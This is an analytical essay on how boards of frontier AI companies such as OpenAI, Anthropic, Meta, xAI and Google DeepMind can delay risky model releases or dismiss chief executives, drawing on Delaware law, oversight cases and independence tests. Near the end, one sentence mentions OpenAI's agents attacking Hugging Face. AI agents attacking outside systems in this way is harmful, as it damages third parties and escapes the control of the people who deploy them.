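No board can measure whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 1%. Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but says these numbers reflect his beliefs and are not precise or stable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A director cannot use either estimate to determine how risky a particular model is.

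The thresholds in the example therefore can't serve as a formula for real decisions. But the chief executive can't measure the risk either, so the uncertainty is no reason to prefer his judgment. The uncertainty also affects the two directors differently. Suppose the tests show only that the chance of an accident is between 0.05% and 1%. The director who counts the company's losses can approve the release, because the whole range is below the 2% threshold. The director who counts everyone's losses can't tell whether the product is safe enough, and has good reason to ask for more tests. Schwarcz suggests that banks in this position should have to leave a margin of safety, going ahead with a venture only if its expected benefits considerably exceed its expected cost to the public.

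Directors may also know less about the risk than the chief executive does. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, published after Altman's dismissal, argues that no group of six people has the range of competence and experience to decide how fast and how safely AI should develop. It would leave those decisions to the industry, governments or international bodies. This is a reasonable objection to letting a board make the final decision for society, but it applies even more strongly to a single chief executive, and someone inside the company has to decide until governments do. Wade and Bach (2023), two business school professors, also want regulation, but they think the OpenAI directors were right to intervene if they truly believed that Altman was taking the company too far from its mission.

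Schwarcz distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that the objection treats as one. Managers know much more than outsiders about how likely a project is to fail, but they have no special expertise in how much weight to give the resulting harm to the public, which is a policy question. In the example, the chief executive may be the best person to estimate whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%, but this gives him no authority to leave out the $5,000bn. His greater knowledge is a reason for directors to become better informed, and would justify deferring to him only if they could not learn enough before the decision to tell a good answer from a bad one.

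### Founders, investors and boards that go too far

If a founder cares more about safety than the investors do, a board that sides with the investors against the founder could make the company more dangerous. Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure "amoral drift", and *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially.

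Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the company's directors. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter point out that the founders' votes could make it harder, or even impossible, for other investors to do so, if the founders were willing to give up profits. Seven co-founders each appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026.

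This is a good reason to defer to the founder when investors want to go faster than he does, but not when he wants to go faster than the directors, as in the release planned for Friday. Directors also can't be sure that a founder who needs billions from investors will keep his priorities. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita concludes that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

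Fried and Reiter make a more direct case against independent boards. They worry that directors who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little, and damage the mission they are trying to protect. They believe this happened at OpenAI in 2023, where the attempt to remove Altman nearly destroyed the company and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start possible competitors. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors had the power to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever responded by giving the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

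The best argument for deference is that intervening can backfire, because this can be true even when the directors understand the risk better than the chief executive. When it is true, they should not intervene. But the evidence comes from two companies, and Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether giving OpenAI's directors so much independence is good for society. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever controlled operations and could get around the directors' decision. A board that can stop a release is in a stronger position, although it still depends on staff who can leave.

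## What the law requires of directors and allows them to do

Under Delaware law, directors may hold back a profitable model, or dismiss the chief executive who wants to ship it, on safety grounds, as long as they inform themselves first, act in good faith and have no private interest in the outcome. This applies to ordinary corporations, public benefit corporations (PBCs) and nonprofits. Directors may hear that the law forbids both decisions because they have to make money for shareholders, but this is mostly wrong. The form of the company affects which reasons directors can rely on and who can sue them.

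The law requires directors to do much less than it allows. They must try to make sure they learn of the most serious risks, but courts seldom hold them liable for what they then decide.

### Ordinary corporations

The board's power to direct the company covers both decisions. Appointing the chief executive is one of the few acts that a board must authorise itself, as Allen (1996), then the senior judge of Delaware's business court, explained in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*.

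Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company rather than for themselves, and care means informing themselves before they decide. If they have done both, the business judgment rule stops a court from reviewing whether the decision was good. Allen thought even a judge who found a decision "stupid" or "egregious" could not hold directors liable if their process was rational or they were trying in good faith to serve the company. He believed that judges and juries are badly placed to second-guess business decisions, and that shareholders who want better judgment should elect other directors.

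Suppose four directors of the invented company vote to delay Friday's model by six weeks, and a rival takes half its customers in the meantime. If a shareholder sued, the court would ask what the directors had read, whether any had a stake in the rival, and whether they honestly believed the delay served the company. It would not ask whether six weeks was too long. The same rule would protect a board that studied the same evidence, voted to ship and then saw the model cause an accident. It would also protect a board's decision to dismiss or keep the chief executive over the launch.

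Directors of an ordinary corporation must, however, be able to connect their decisions to value for stockholders. In the earlier example, a release with a 1% chance of an accident was worthwhile for the company but not for the public. A director could vote against the release because she thinks the real chance might be 3%, or because customers and regulators would punish a careless company. Her legal position would be weaker if she accepted the figures, agreed that stockholders would be better off with the release, and refused only for the sake of outsiders. Courts rarely question the stated reasons of directors without a conflict of interest, so this requirement probably affects what directors write in the minutes more than how they vote. It still discourages them from openly discussing the largest losses.

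### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can openly cite harm to the public as their reason for a decision, because the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to weigh outsiders' interests as well as stockholders'. In the same example, they could easily defend refusing the release.

Approving it might also be easy to defend, because the statute does not specify how much weight each interest gets. A director meets the duty if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict of interest.

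Few people can challenge how the directors strike the balance. The statute gives the people affected by a company no claim against its directors, so the victims of an accident could not sue them for giving the danger too little weight. Only stockholders can sue, and at a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's valuation in February 2026, 2% was worth $7.6bn. None of its co-founders appeared to own quite enough to sue alone, although any two of them could have sued together. The threshold is far lower at a listed company, where shares worth $2m are enough.

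A stockholder who sued would have little chance of winning damages. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, the Delaware Code does not treat a failure to balance competing interests as bad faith or disloyalty. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for most lesser failings. Stockholders are also unlikely to defend the public's interests, because they may be more inclined to complain that a board gave up too much profit than that it took too little care.

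A public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. PBC status therefore puts little legal pressure on careless directors, though it does give legal protection to cautious ones.

### Nonprofits

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. Revenue matters only if it serves that mission. The directors may dismiss a successful chief executive if they honestly believe this is best for the mission, and OpenAI's board had this freedom in November 2023. A nonprofit board is more likely to breach its duty by putting revenue ahead of the mission than by giving up revenue for it.

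Enforcing the duty usually falls to a public official. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people whom a nonprofit exists to benefit, and in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, even if incorporated in another state. These officials do not attend board meetings, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review of OpenAI in October 2024 in response to news that it planned to become a for-profit company. This was almost a year after the board had dismissed Altman and taken him back.

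Holden Karnofsky argues in his 2022 essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that nonprofit boards have great power and almost no accountability. Karnofsky ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and had served on many nonprofit boards, including OpenAI's. He thinks an important job goes best when one person has the power to do it, enough time for it, clear responsibility for the result, and something to lose if it goes badly. A chief executive usually has all of these. A director has the power but may spend only a few hours a year on the role, and nobody is sure which director is responsible for what.

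These weaknesses affect company boards too, but shareholders can replace a company's directors, while at a typical nonprofit only the other directors can remove a director. Company directors also know they are supposed to increase the company's value, whereas a nonprofit's mission can be so vague that two directors judge the same chief executive by different standards. OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity is easily vague enough for this to happen.

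Karnofsky bases his argument on his own experience and deliberately gives no real examples. His claim that accountability is close to zero leaves out the attorneys general, though their supervision is too distant to add much. He does not conclude that boards should defer more. He likes Hoffman's traffic light, but thinks that even at green, directors should judge the chief executive's performance, protect the board's own powers, choose its members, and watch for risks that a future chief executive could not undo. He thinks they should mostly stay out of the way on everything else.

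Karnofsky thinks the best test of a director is whether she would get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, this would help the mission. His examples of irreversible risks are mostly dangers to the organisation, such as running out of money. He wants boards to anticipate these risks because replacing the chief executive afterwards would not be enough to recover. This reason applies even more strongly to a release that could cause a catastrophe.

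### The oversight duty

Delaware law imposes an oversight duty that bears directly on safety. Directors must set up a system for reporting central risks to the board, and must heed its warnings.

In 1963, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing by employees. Chancellor Allen reinterpreted that ruling in the Caremark case. He agreed that directors may assume their employees are honest unless they have grounds to suspect otherwise, but he thought they still needed a reporting system.

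Caremark was a healthcare company that supplied treatments such as infusions and growth hormone. Federal law prohibited it from paying doctors to refer patients covered by the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of them also prescribed its products. Prosecutors alleged that one doctor in Minneapolis had received more than $1.1m to distribute a growth hormone drug. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250m in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

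Allen thought the shareholders' case was extremely weak. Caremark had a written guide to contracts with doctors, an internal audit plan, an outside auditor and a board committee on ethics, and lawyers had advised the directors that the contracts were legal. He approved a settlement that made modest changes to the company's procedures. The case became important for his account of directors' duty to try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for getting timely and accurate information to management and the board. They breach this duty only through a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a system. He defended this high bar by arguing that a lower one would make capable people less willing to serve on boards.

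Allen was assessing a settlement, not ruling after a trial, but the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard in 2006. In 2019 it allowed a claim under that standard to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. In that decision, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) set out the facts as the shareholder had alleged them, because there had not yet been a trial.

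Inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's factories since 2009, including condensation dripping into the food. In 2014 the company received ten positive tests for the bacterium listeria. The minutes of that year's board meetings do not mention the tests. They contain only brief remarks about factory operations, a good report from an environmental regulator and a note that an outside audit of sanitation "went well". The directors first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after a limited recall, and left the response to management. In March, two days after a further recall, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, the management and the employees. Blue Bell recalled all its products in April. Eight people had fallen ill, and three of them died.

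The following February, the directors voted to stop the chief executive, Paul Kruse, from also serving as chairman. When he threatened to resign, they voted again and let him keep both posts. The board in effect followed the rule of backing the chief executive, but did so without knowing the results of his own tests.

According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring management to pass on important safety reports. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly told them about operations. The court did not accept this as board-level oversight, because regulators' reports had gone to management and managers at nearly any company discuss operations with the board. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company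 that sold practically nothing but ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

A board has wide discretion over how to do this. It might set up a committee, schedule a discussion every quarter, or hire an outside auditor who reports to the directors. Strine asked only whether the board had tried to create such a system, not whether it would have worked.

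### Why oversight suits rarely succeed

A board that has set up almost any reasonable system for monitoring risks will usually win if shareholders sue. Strine lists several cases that courts dismissed even though the damage was severe. General Motors had sold cars in which customers died, Citigroup had lost billions on subprime mortgages, and a bank had paid $50m over failures to comply with a law against financial crime. Each board had some arrangement for reporting or monitoring risks. Shareholders could argue that the arrangement should have been better, but that is not evidence that the directors acted in bad faith.

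A claim of this kind belongs to the company, so the directors normally decide whether to bring it. To sue without their consent, a shareholder must also show reason to doubt that a majority of the board could decide impartially. In the related claim against Blue Bell's executives, the shareholder had to raise doubts about directors who held eight of the 15 votes, and the lower court counted only seven. The Supreme Court also doubted the impartiality of a retired finance chief, whose vote made eight. He had spent 28 years at the company and owed his career to the Kruse family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

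The Blue Bell shareholder won only the right to continue the suit and demand evidence. A Delaware court later applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* finds that courts have become more receptive to oversight suits in recent years. But shareholders must still prove bad faith, which is a major obstacle.

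Model safety is probably as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A board with no committee, schedule or reports on model safety would be taking a serious legal risk. A committee that received quarterly reports could greatly reduce that risk, even if it never delayed a release. Ignoring a clear warning would be a greater legal risk for the directors. Suppose a director of the invented company learned on Wednesday that the tests were incomplete and told her colleagues. If they knowingly did nothing, they would be much closer to bad faith than if they had looked into it and decided to ship.

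The duty also fits catastrophic risk imperfectly. It applies most clearly to breaches of the law, but a lawful release can still be extremely dangerous. The Citigroup case suggests that courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging the dangers of a lawful business.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's directors have more specific obligations on safety. The company first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 Jennings said in a statement that she did not object to the plan, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose it in court. Both relied on commitments from the company, which are set out most fully in the memorandum of understanding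 that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI.

OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. This excludes "any other interest", not just that of stockholders. The rule relies on a provision of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* that lets a charter change a board's usual powers and duties. It also covers decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In the release example, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $10bn gain to the company as a reason in itself, but they could still count the model's benefits to the public.

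The memorandum does not define a safety and security issue. Blocking a release because its safeguards are weak is clearly one. Dismissing a chief executive for misleading the board about test results probably is too. It is less clear whether the directors could consider the effect on investors if they also objected to his spending or his treatment of colleagues. A director might also argue that profits serve the mission by paying for safety research, which would allow the board to consider finances even on safety issues.

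The SSC can order measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The Foundation and the Group must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release. The memorandum does not specifically mention stopping a training run, though a pause in training could count as a measure to reduce a risk. It also does not require the committee to use any of these powers.

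The two boards need only be partly separate. The SSC must remain a committee of the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the Group. He may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and must receive the information the Group's directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. All the remaining directors may sit on both boards. Those who do must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the Group's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

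Most of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board decides who qualifies.

### How the attorneys general can enforce the conditions

California's memorandum is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes about it. The attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain major changes, such as a change in control of the Group or a reduction in the Foundation's rights to appoint the Group's directors, and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the Group four times a year. Both attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, according to *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*.

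The attorneys general's powers mostly concern changes to OpenAI's structure. OpenAI does not have to notify either of them before it releases a dangerous model or dismisses its chief executive. The Foundation controls the Group only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board decides whether to keep them. An attorney general could object if the directors gave up the shares, but the directors have the first responsibility for defending the Foundation's control.

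Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This overlooks 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to use its control by dismissing Altman. But Altman returned within days, which supports Weissman's broader point that legal control may not be enough.

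The Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI, worth some $130bn, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Halting a major release could therefore reduce what the Foundation can spend on charitable work. OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

### Newer rules on AI

AI-specific laws mostly place duties on the company and let it decide what its board should do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in addressing the board's role. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to make a supervisory board or another suitable independent body, such as a board's risk or audit committee, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show by other means that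 it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to describe the internal governance that will put it into practice. Directors do not have to approve the framework or any particular release. Developers must also give employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, and must generally share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation, which is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions.

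New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to have a board committee and an outside auditor, but the accord, unlike these statutes, cannot be enforced in court.

The state laws may matter to directors beyond the penalties they impose. Once a company has a legal duty to manage catastrophic risk, a board that makes no effort to monitor that risk is neglecting legal compliance as well as a business danger. The oversight duty most clearly covers failures to monitor legal compliance. A federal statute that overrode the state laws could weaken this argument but would not necessarily change directors' duties under Delaware company law.

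## Checking whether directors are independent of the chief executive

OpenAI Group and most listed companies decide for themselves which directors count as independent, so anyone who wants to know whether a board could oppose its chief executive has to check. Much of the information needed is public.

### A test in six questions

These questions apply to each director in turn.

- Who appointed her, and who can remove her? If her seat depends on the chief executive, she may lose it by voting against him.
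- What does she own or earn? Shares, options and fees all count, because a delayed release can reduce their value.
- Does her own company or employer do business with the developer? A customer, supplier or investor may need the chief executive's goodwill.
- Does she have personal ties to him? These include family, old friendships, past favours and the hope of a job.
- Does she sit on another of the company's boards? If one board supervises the other, a director on both is supervising herself.
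- Does she have the time, the expertise and the help to form her own view? Help means staff and lawyers who work for the board and do not report to the chief executive.

Few directors give a perfect answer to every question, so the next step is to check whether those without serious ties would still have a majority if all the others sided with the chief executive. A board can include several independent people and still fail this test. Time and expertise also matter, because a director with no ties may still have to take the chief executive's word about what a model can do.

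Stock exchanges judge independence mainly by employment and money. Besides its general test of a "material relationship", the New York Stock Exchange sets firm limits. A director is not independent if, in the past three years, she has worked for the company or it has paid her more than $120,000 in any one year, not counting her fees as a director. Business between the company and her employer disqualifies her only if it exceeds $1m or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is larger. A bank with $20bn in revenue could therefore pay a developer $400m a year, and the bank's chief executive could still count as an independent director of the developer.

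The exchange allows a director to count as independent even if she owns a large number of shares. This makes sense if a director's job is to protect shareholders from managers, but less sense for safety. In the earlier example of a release with a 1% chance of an accident, a director with a large shareholding would have had the same financial reason as the chief executive to approve the release, even if she disliked him.

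The exchange's rules also set no firm limit on friendship. In 2016 three directors of Facebook, now Meta, negotiated with its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, about a new class of shares that would let him sell stock without losing control. The company considered all three independent. According to filings in a shareholders' lawsuit, one of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, texted Zuckerberg during the talks with advice on how to win over the other two. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial. Delaware judges pay more attention to such ties than the exchanges do. For example, they questioned the impartiality of Blue Bell's retired finance chief.

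### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members when it dismissed Altman. Three worked for the company, namely Altman, Brockman (the president and chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo (the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Toner (a researcher at Georgetown University). A majority took four votes, so the outsiders could not act against Altman's wishes unless an employee joined them, as Sutskever did that month.

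The outsiders had been much stronger at the start of the year, when they held six of the board's nine seats and a motion needed only five votes to pass. Three of them left within a few months. Hoffman wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, ran for president. The third was Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. The remaining directors reportedly could not agree on whom to add.

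Individually, the three remaining outsiders did fairly well on the test. Nobody outside the board could remove them, and OpenAI said its independent directors held no equity. D'Angelo had a business tie, because Quora sold access to OpenAI's and its competitors' models through its app Poe. The board's weakness was that the outsiders had only half the votes, even if all three were completely independent.

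### OpenAI since March 2024

By March 2024, D'Angelo was the only outsider left from the old board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, had become chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had also joined. OpenAI then added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Altman regained his seat at the same time. He was the only employee among the seven directors, so the outsiders no longer needed an insider's vote.

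The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time that none of the three new outside directors had known strong ties to Altman, and that neither Microsoft nor the other investors had won a seat. But he thought the board had lost nearly everyone who understood the technology. With Sutskever, Brockman and Toner gone, he wrote, no director except perhaps D'Angelo could check Altman's technical claims or risk estimates. He expected the directors, who were busy with other jobs, to let Altman do as he liked except in a crisis. The new board therefore had more votes independent of Altman but was less able to assess a model for itself.

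A director's answers to the test can also change after her appointment. Simo left the board in 2025 to run OpenAI's applications business under Altman. Any director who would like an executive job has a reason to stay on good terms with the person who could offer it, though Simo's move is not evidence that she was lenient with Altman as a director. Taylor also has a business tie to OpenAI, because he runs Sierra, a startup that builds customer service software on models from OpenAI and others.

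OpenAI partly filled the gap in expertise in August 2024 by appointing Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, who became chair of the SSC.

Since the restructuring of October 2025, a check has to cover two boards, the Foundation's and the Group's. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so when they review the Group's decisions, they are largely reviewing their own. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the Group's board.

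In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bankers to its board ahead of a possible share listing, Asianet Newsable reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. David Vélez is the founder and chief executive of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. Robin Vince is the chief executive of Bank of New York Mellon and chairs OpenAI's audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. Neither man works for Altman, and both understand finance well. But both of their banks use OpenAI's products, and someone who runs a large bank has little time to study the dangers of a new model. Their appointment probably improves the board's oversight of finances much more than its oversight of catastrophic risk, for which it does little.

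The Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He once worked at OpenAI. He sits on the Foundation's board and the SSC, but is only an observer on the Group's board, so he can follow its discussions but not vote. He also has a role in government, where he recuses himself from matters that would conflict with his board seat.

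On paper, Christiano can therefore vote in the SSC to halt a release and vote as a Foundation director to replace the Group's directors. He could not vote if the Group's board were deciding whether to keep Altman. Christiano wrote that joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

### Anthropic and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

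The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trust in 2023 as an experiment. The founders thought directors who answered only to stockholders would put investors ahead of the public, so they gave the trust a special class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect and remove some directors. The number was to rise in stages to a majority.

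The trustees come from a small circle. Anthropic's board picked the first five, who included Christiano, after a year of searching and interviews. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Christiano left in 2024 to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The company expected the trust to intervene in extreme events, such as pressure to launch a model before anyone had carefully evaluated it for catastrophic risk, but not in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

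The trustees cannot stop such a launch themselves, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive either. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to act, or replace them with others who would, which could take longer than the few days before a release.

By October 2026 the trust had elected four directors, one of whom, the software executive Jay Kreps, had joined in 2024 and resigned in May 2026. The three still on the board were Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the other three directors. Holders of common stock had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors had elected Yasmin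 Razavi.

The trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but while one of its seats was empty, its three directors could not outvote the chief executive, Amodei, without another director's vote. Under the charter then in force, he could break a tie. If the trust's directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to ship it, he would have decided. OpenAI's outside directors had a similar problem in November 2023, also because of departures.

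The company amended its share structure again for its stock market listing in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, the trust's directors will make up a majority of the board's authorised seats, which include vacant ones. A new company owned by seven of the co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the Class T nor the Class F stock gives its holder any claim on Anthropic's profits.

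Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observed. If no majority agrees, the share generally follows the public stockholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. This differs from a company with one controlling shareholder, because Amodei cannot decide alone. But he needs only three allies, one of the other founders is his sister, and several of the seven have worked together for more than a decade.

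It is harder to establish how easily others could override the trust. In 2023 Anthropic described the stockholders' power to change the trust without the trustees' consent as a "failsafe" for an untested design, and said that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. loops found no such mechanism in the pre-listing charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which is not public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters.

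If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is well protected against outside investors but less so against the people who run the company. Investors who wanted faster releases would need the founders' help to weaken it. If the founders disagreed with the trustees over a release, they could seek support from employees they had hired and made rich. The employees might side with the trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its views on safety. Either way, the trustees would know during any dispute that they could lose their powers.

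The board's internal arrangements look more conventional. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally expects independent directors to nominate directors, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a "controlled company". Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell form the safety and risk committee. Narasimhan knows drug safety, where a company must test a product before selling it, but neither man has a background in AI research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

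The founders' extra votes can lapse. According to Libnanews, the company cancels the share if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days and a further 450 days then pass. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so stockholders could replace only about a third of the directors each year. The trust would keep its own seats unless its powers had changed in the meantime.

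### Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

At Meta, Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes, so he can choose and remove every director. Outside directors have a majority on the board and could vote to delay a model or dismiss him, but he could then replace them. In 2026 Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick as its president the month after she left its board. Outside shareholders have even less influence than the directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta spent years resisting investors who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn to settle claims on the subject.

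At SpaceX, which owns xAI, the directors' friendships and business ties with Musk hardly matter. Because of his Class B shares, even directors with no ties to him could not make his dismissal last.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet and has no board of outside directors that could overrule its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and answers to its board. Pichai does not control that board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, both sit on it and together hold slightly more than half of the shareholder votes. Alphabet's directors can therefore oppose Pichai with less risk than Meta's directors face in opposing Zuckerberg, as long as the founders agree with them. Alphabet's directors also oversee a vast advertising business and many other matters, which leaves them less time for AI safety. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more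 independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

| Board | Who can replace the directors | Could outsiders outvote the chief executive? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The directors themselves | Only with an employee's vote | Half the directors were employees |
| OpenAI, March 2024 | The directors themselves | Yes | Little expertise in AI |
| OpenAI, December 2026 | The Foundation's board | Yes | Most Foundation directors also sit on the Group's board |
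| Anthropic, November 2026 | The trust for most seats, mainly the founders for the rest | Yes, if the trust's seats are full | Founders and staff may be able to overrule the trust |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Yes, but he could then replace them | One person holds most of the votes |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Musk | Not with lasting effect | Only Musk's shares can remove him |
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Page and Brin together | Yes, with the founders' support | No outside directors for DeepMind itself |

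### Why successful chief executives get friendlier boards

A board's independence tends to decline while its chief executive is doing well. The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach explained why in a 1998 paper, *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. They treated a board's membership as the outcome of bargaining between the directors and the chief executive, whereas earlier theories mostly took it as given.

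In their model, nobody knows at first how able a new chief executive is. If the early results are good, the directors raise their estimate of his ability above that of a likely replacement, and he can bargain over the terms on which he stays. He may ask for more pay, but he also wants to keep his job, so he presses for new directors who will monitor him less closely and are less likely to discover later that his performance has slipped. If the early results are poor, he has nothing to bargain with, and the board either replaces him or becomes more independent.

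Suppose the directors expect a successful chief executive to earn the company $14bn a year and the best available replacement to earn it $10bn (these numbers are invented). He wants a friend to fill a vacant board seat, and the directors think this would cost the company $1bn a year in mistakes that a stricter director would prevent. They would still rather accept his friend than lose him. If he performed no better than the likely replacement, they would have no reason to accept even a small cost.

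The model predicts that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays, and that companies add independent directors after bad results. In a 1988 study of large American companies, Hermalin and Weisbach had already found that outsiders were more likely to join boards after poor performance. The model assumes that directors measure success by the company's results. At a frontier developer, a more capable AI model can improve those results while increasing catastrophic risk, so the chief executive may have the most bargaining power when the public most needs a strict board.

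Anthropic's founders obtained 50.1% of the general votes shortly before investors were expected to value the company at $1.5 trillion, which fits the theory. OpenAI fits it less well. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted in March 2024, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, that Altman's supporters would gradually replace the outsiders until Altman had a secure majority. The appointments since then do not clearly support his prediction. Kolter and Christiano are both experts who could challenge Altman, and Brockman had not regained his seat when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

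Christiano's arrival could even support the theory in reverse, because it came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when Altman's bargaining position on safety was presumably weaker. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had to meet California's October 2026 deadline for a second director who served only on the Foundation's board.

### Two directors who criticised in public

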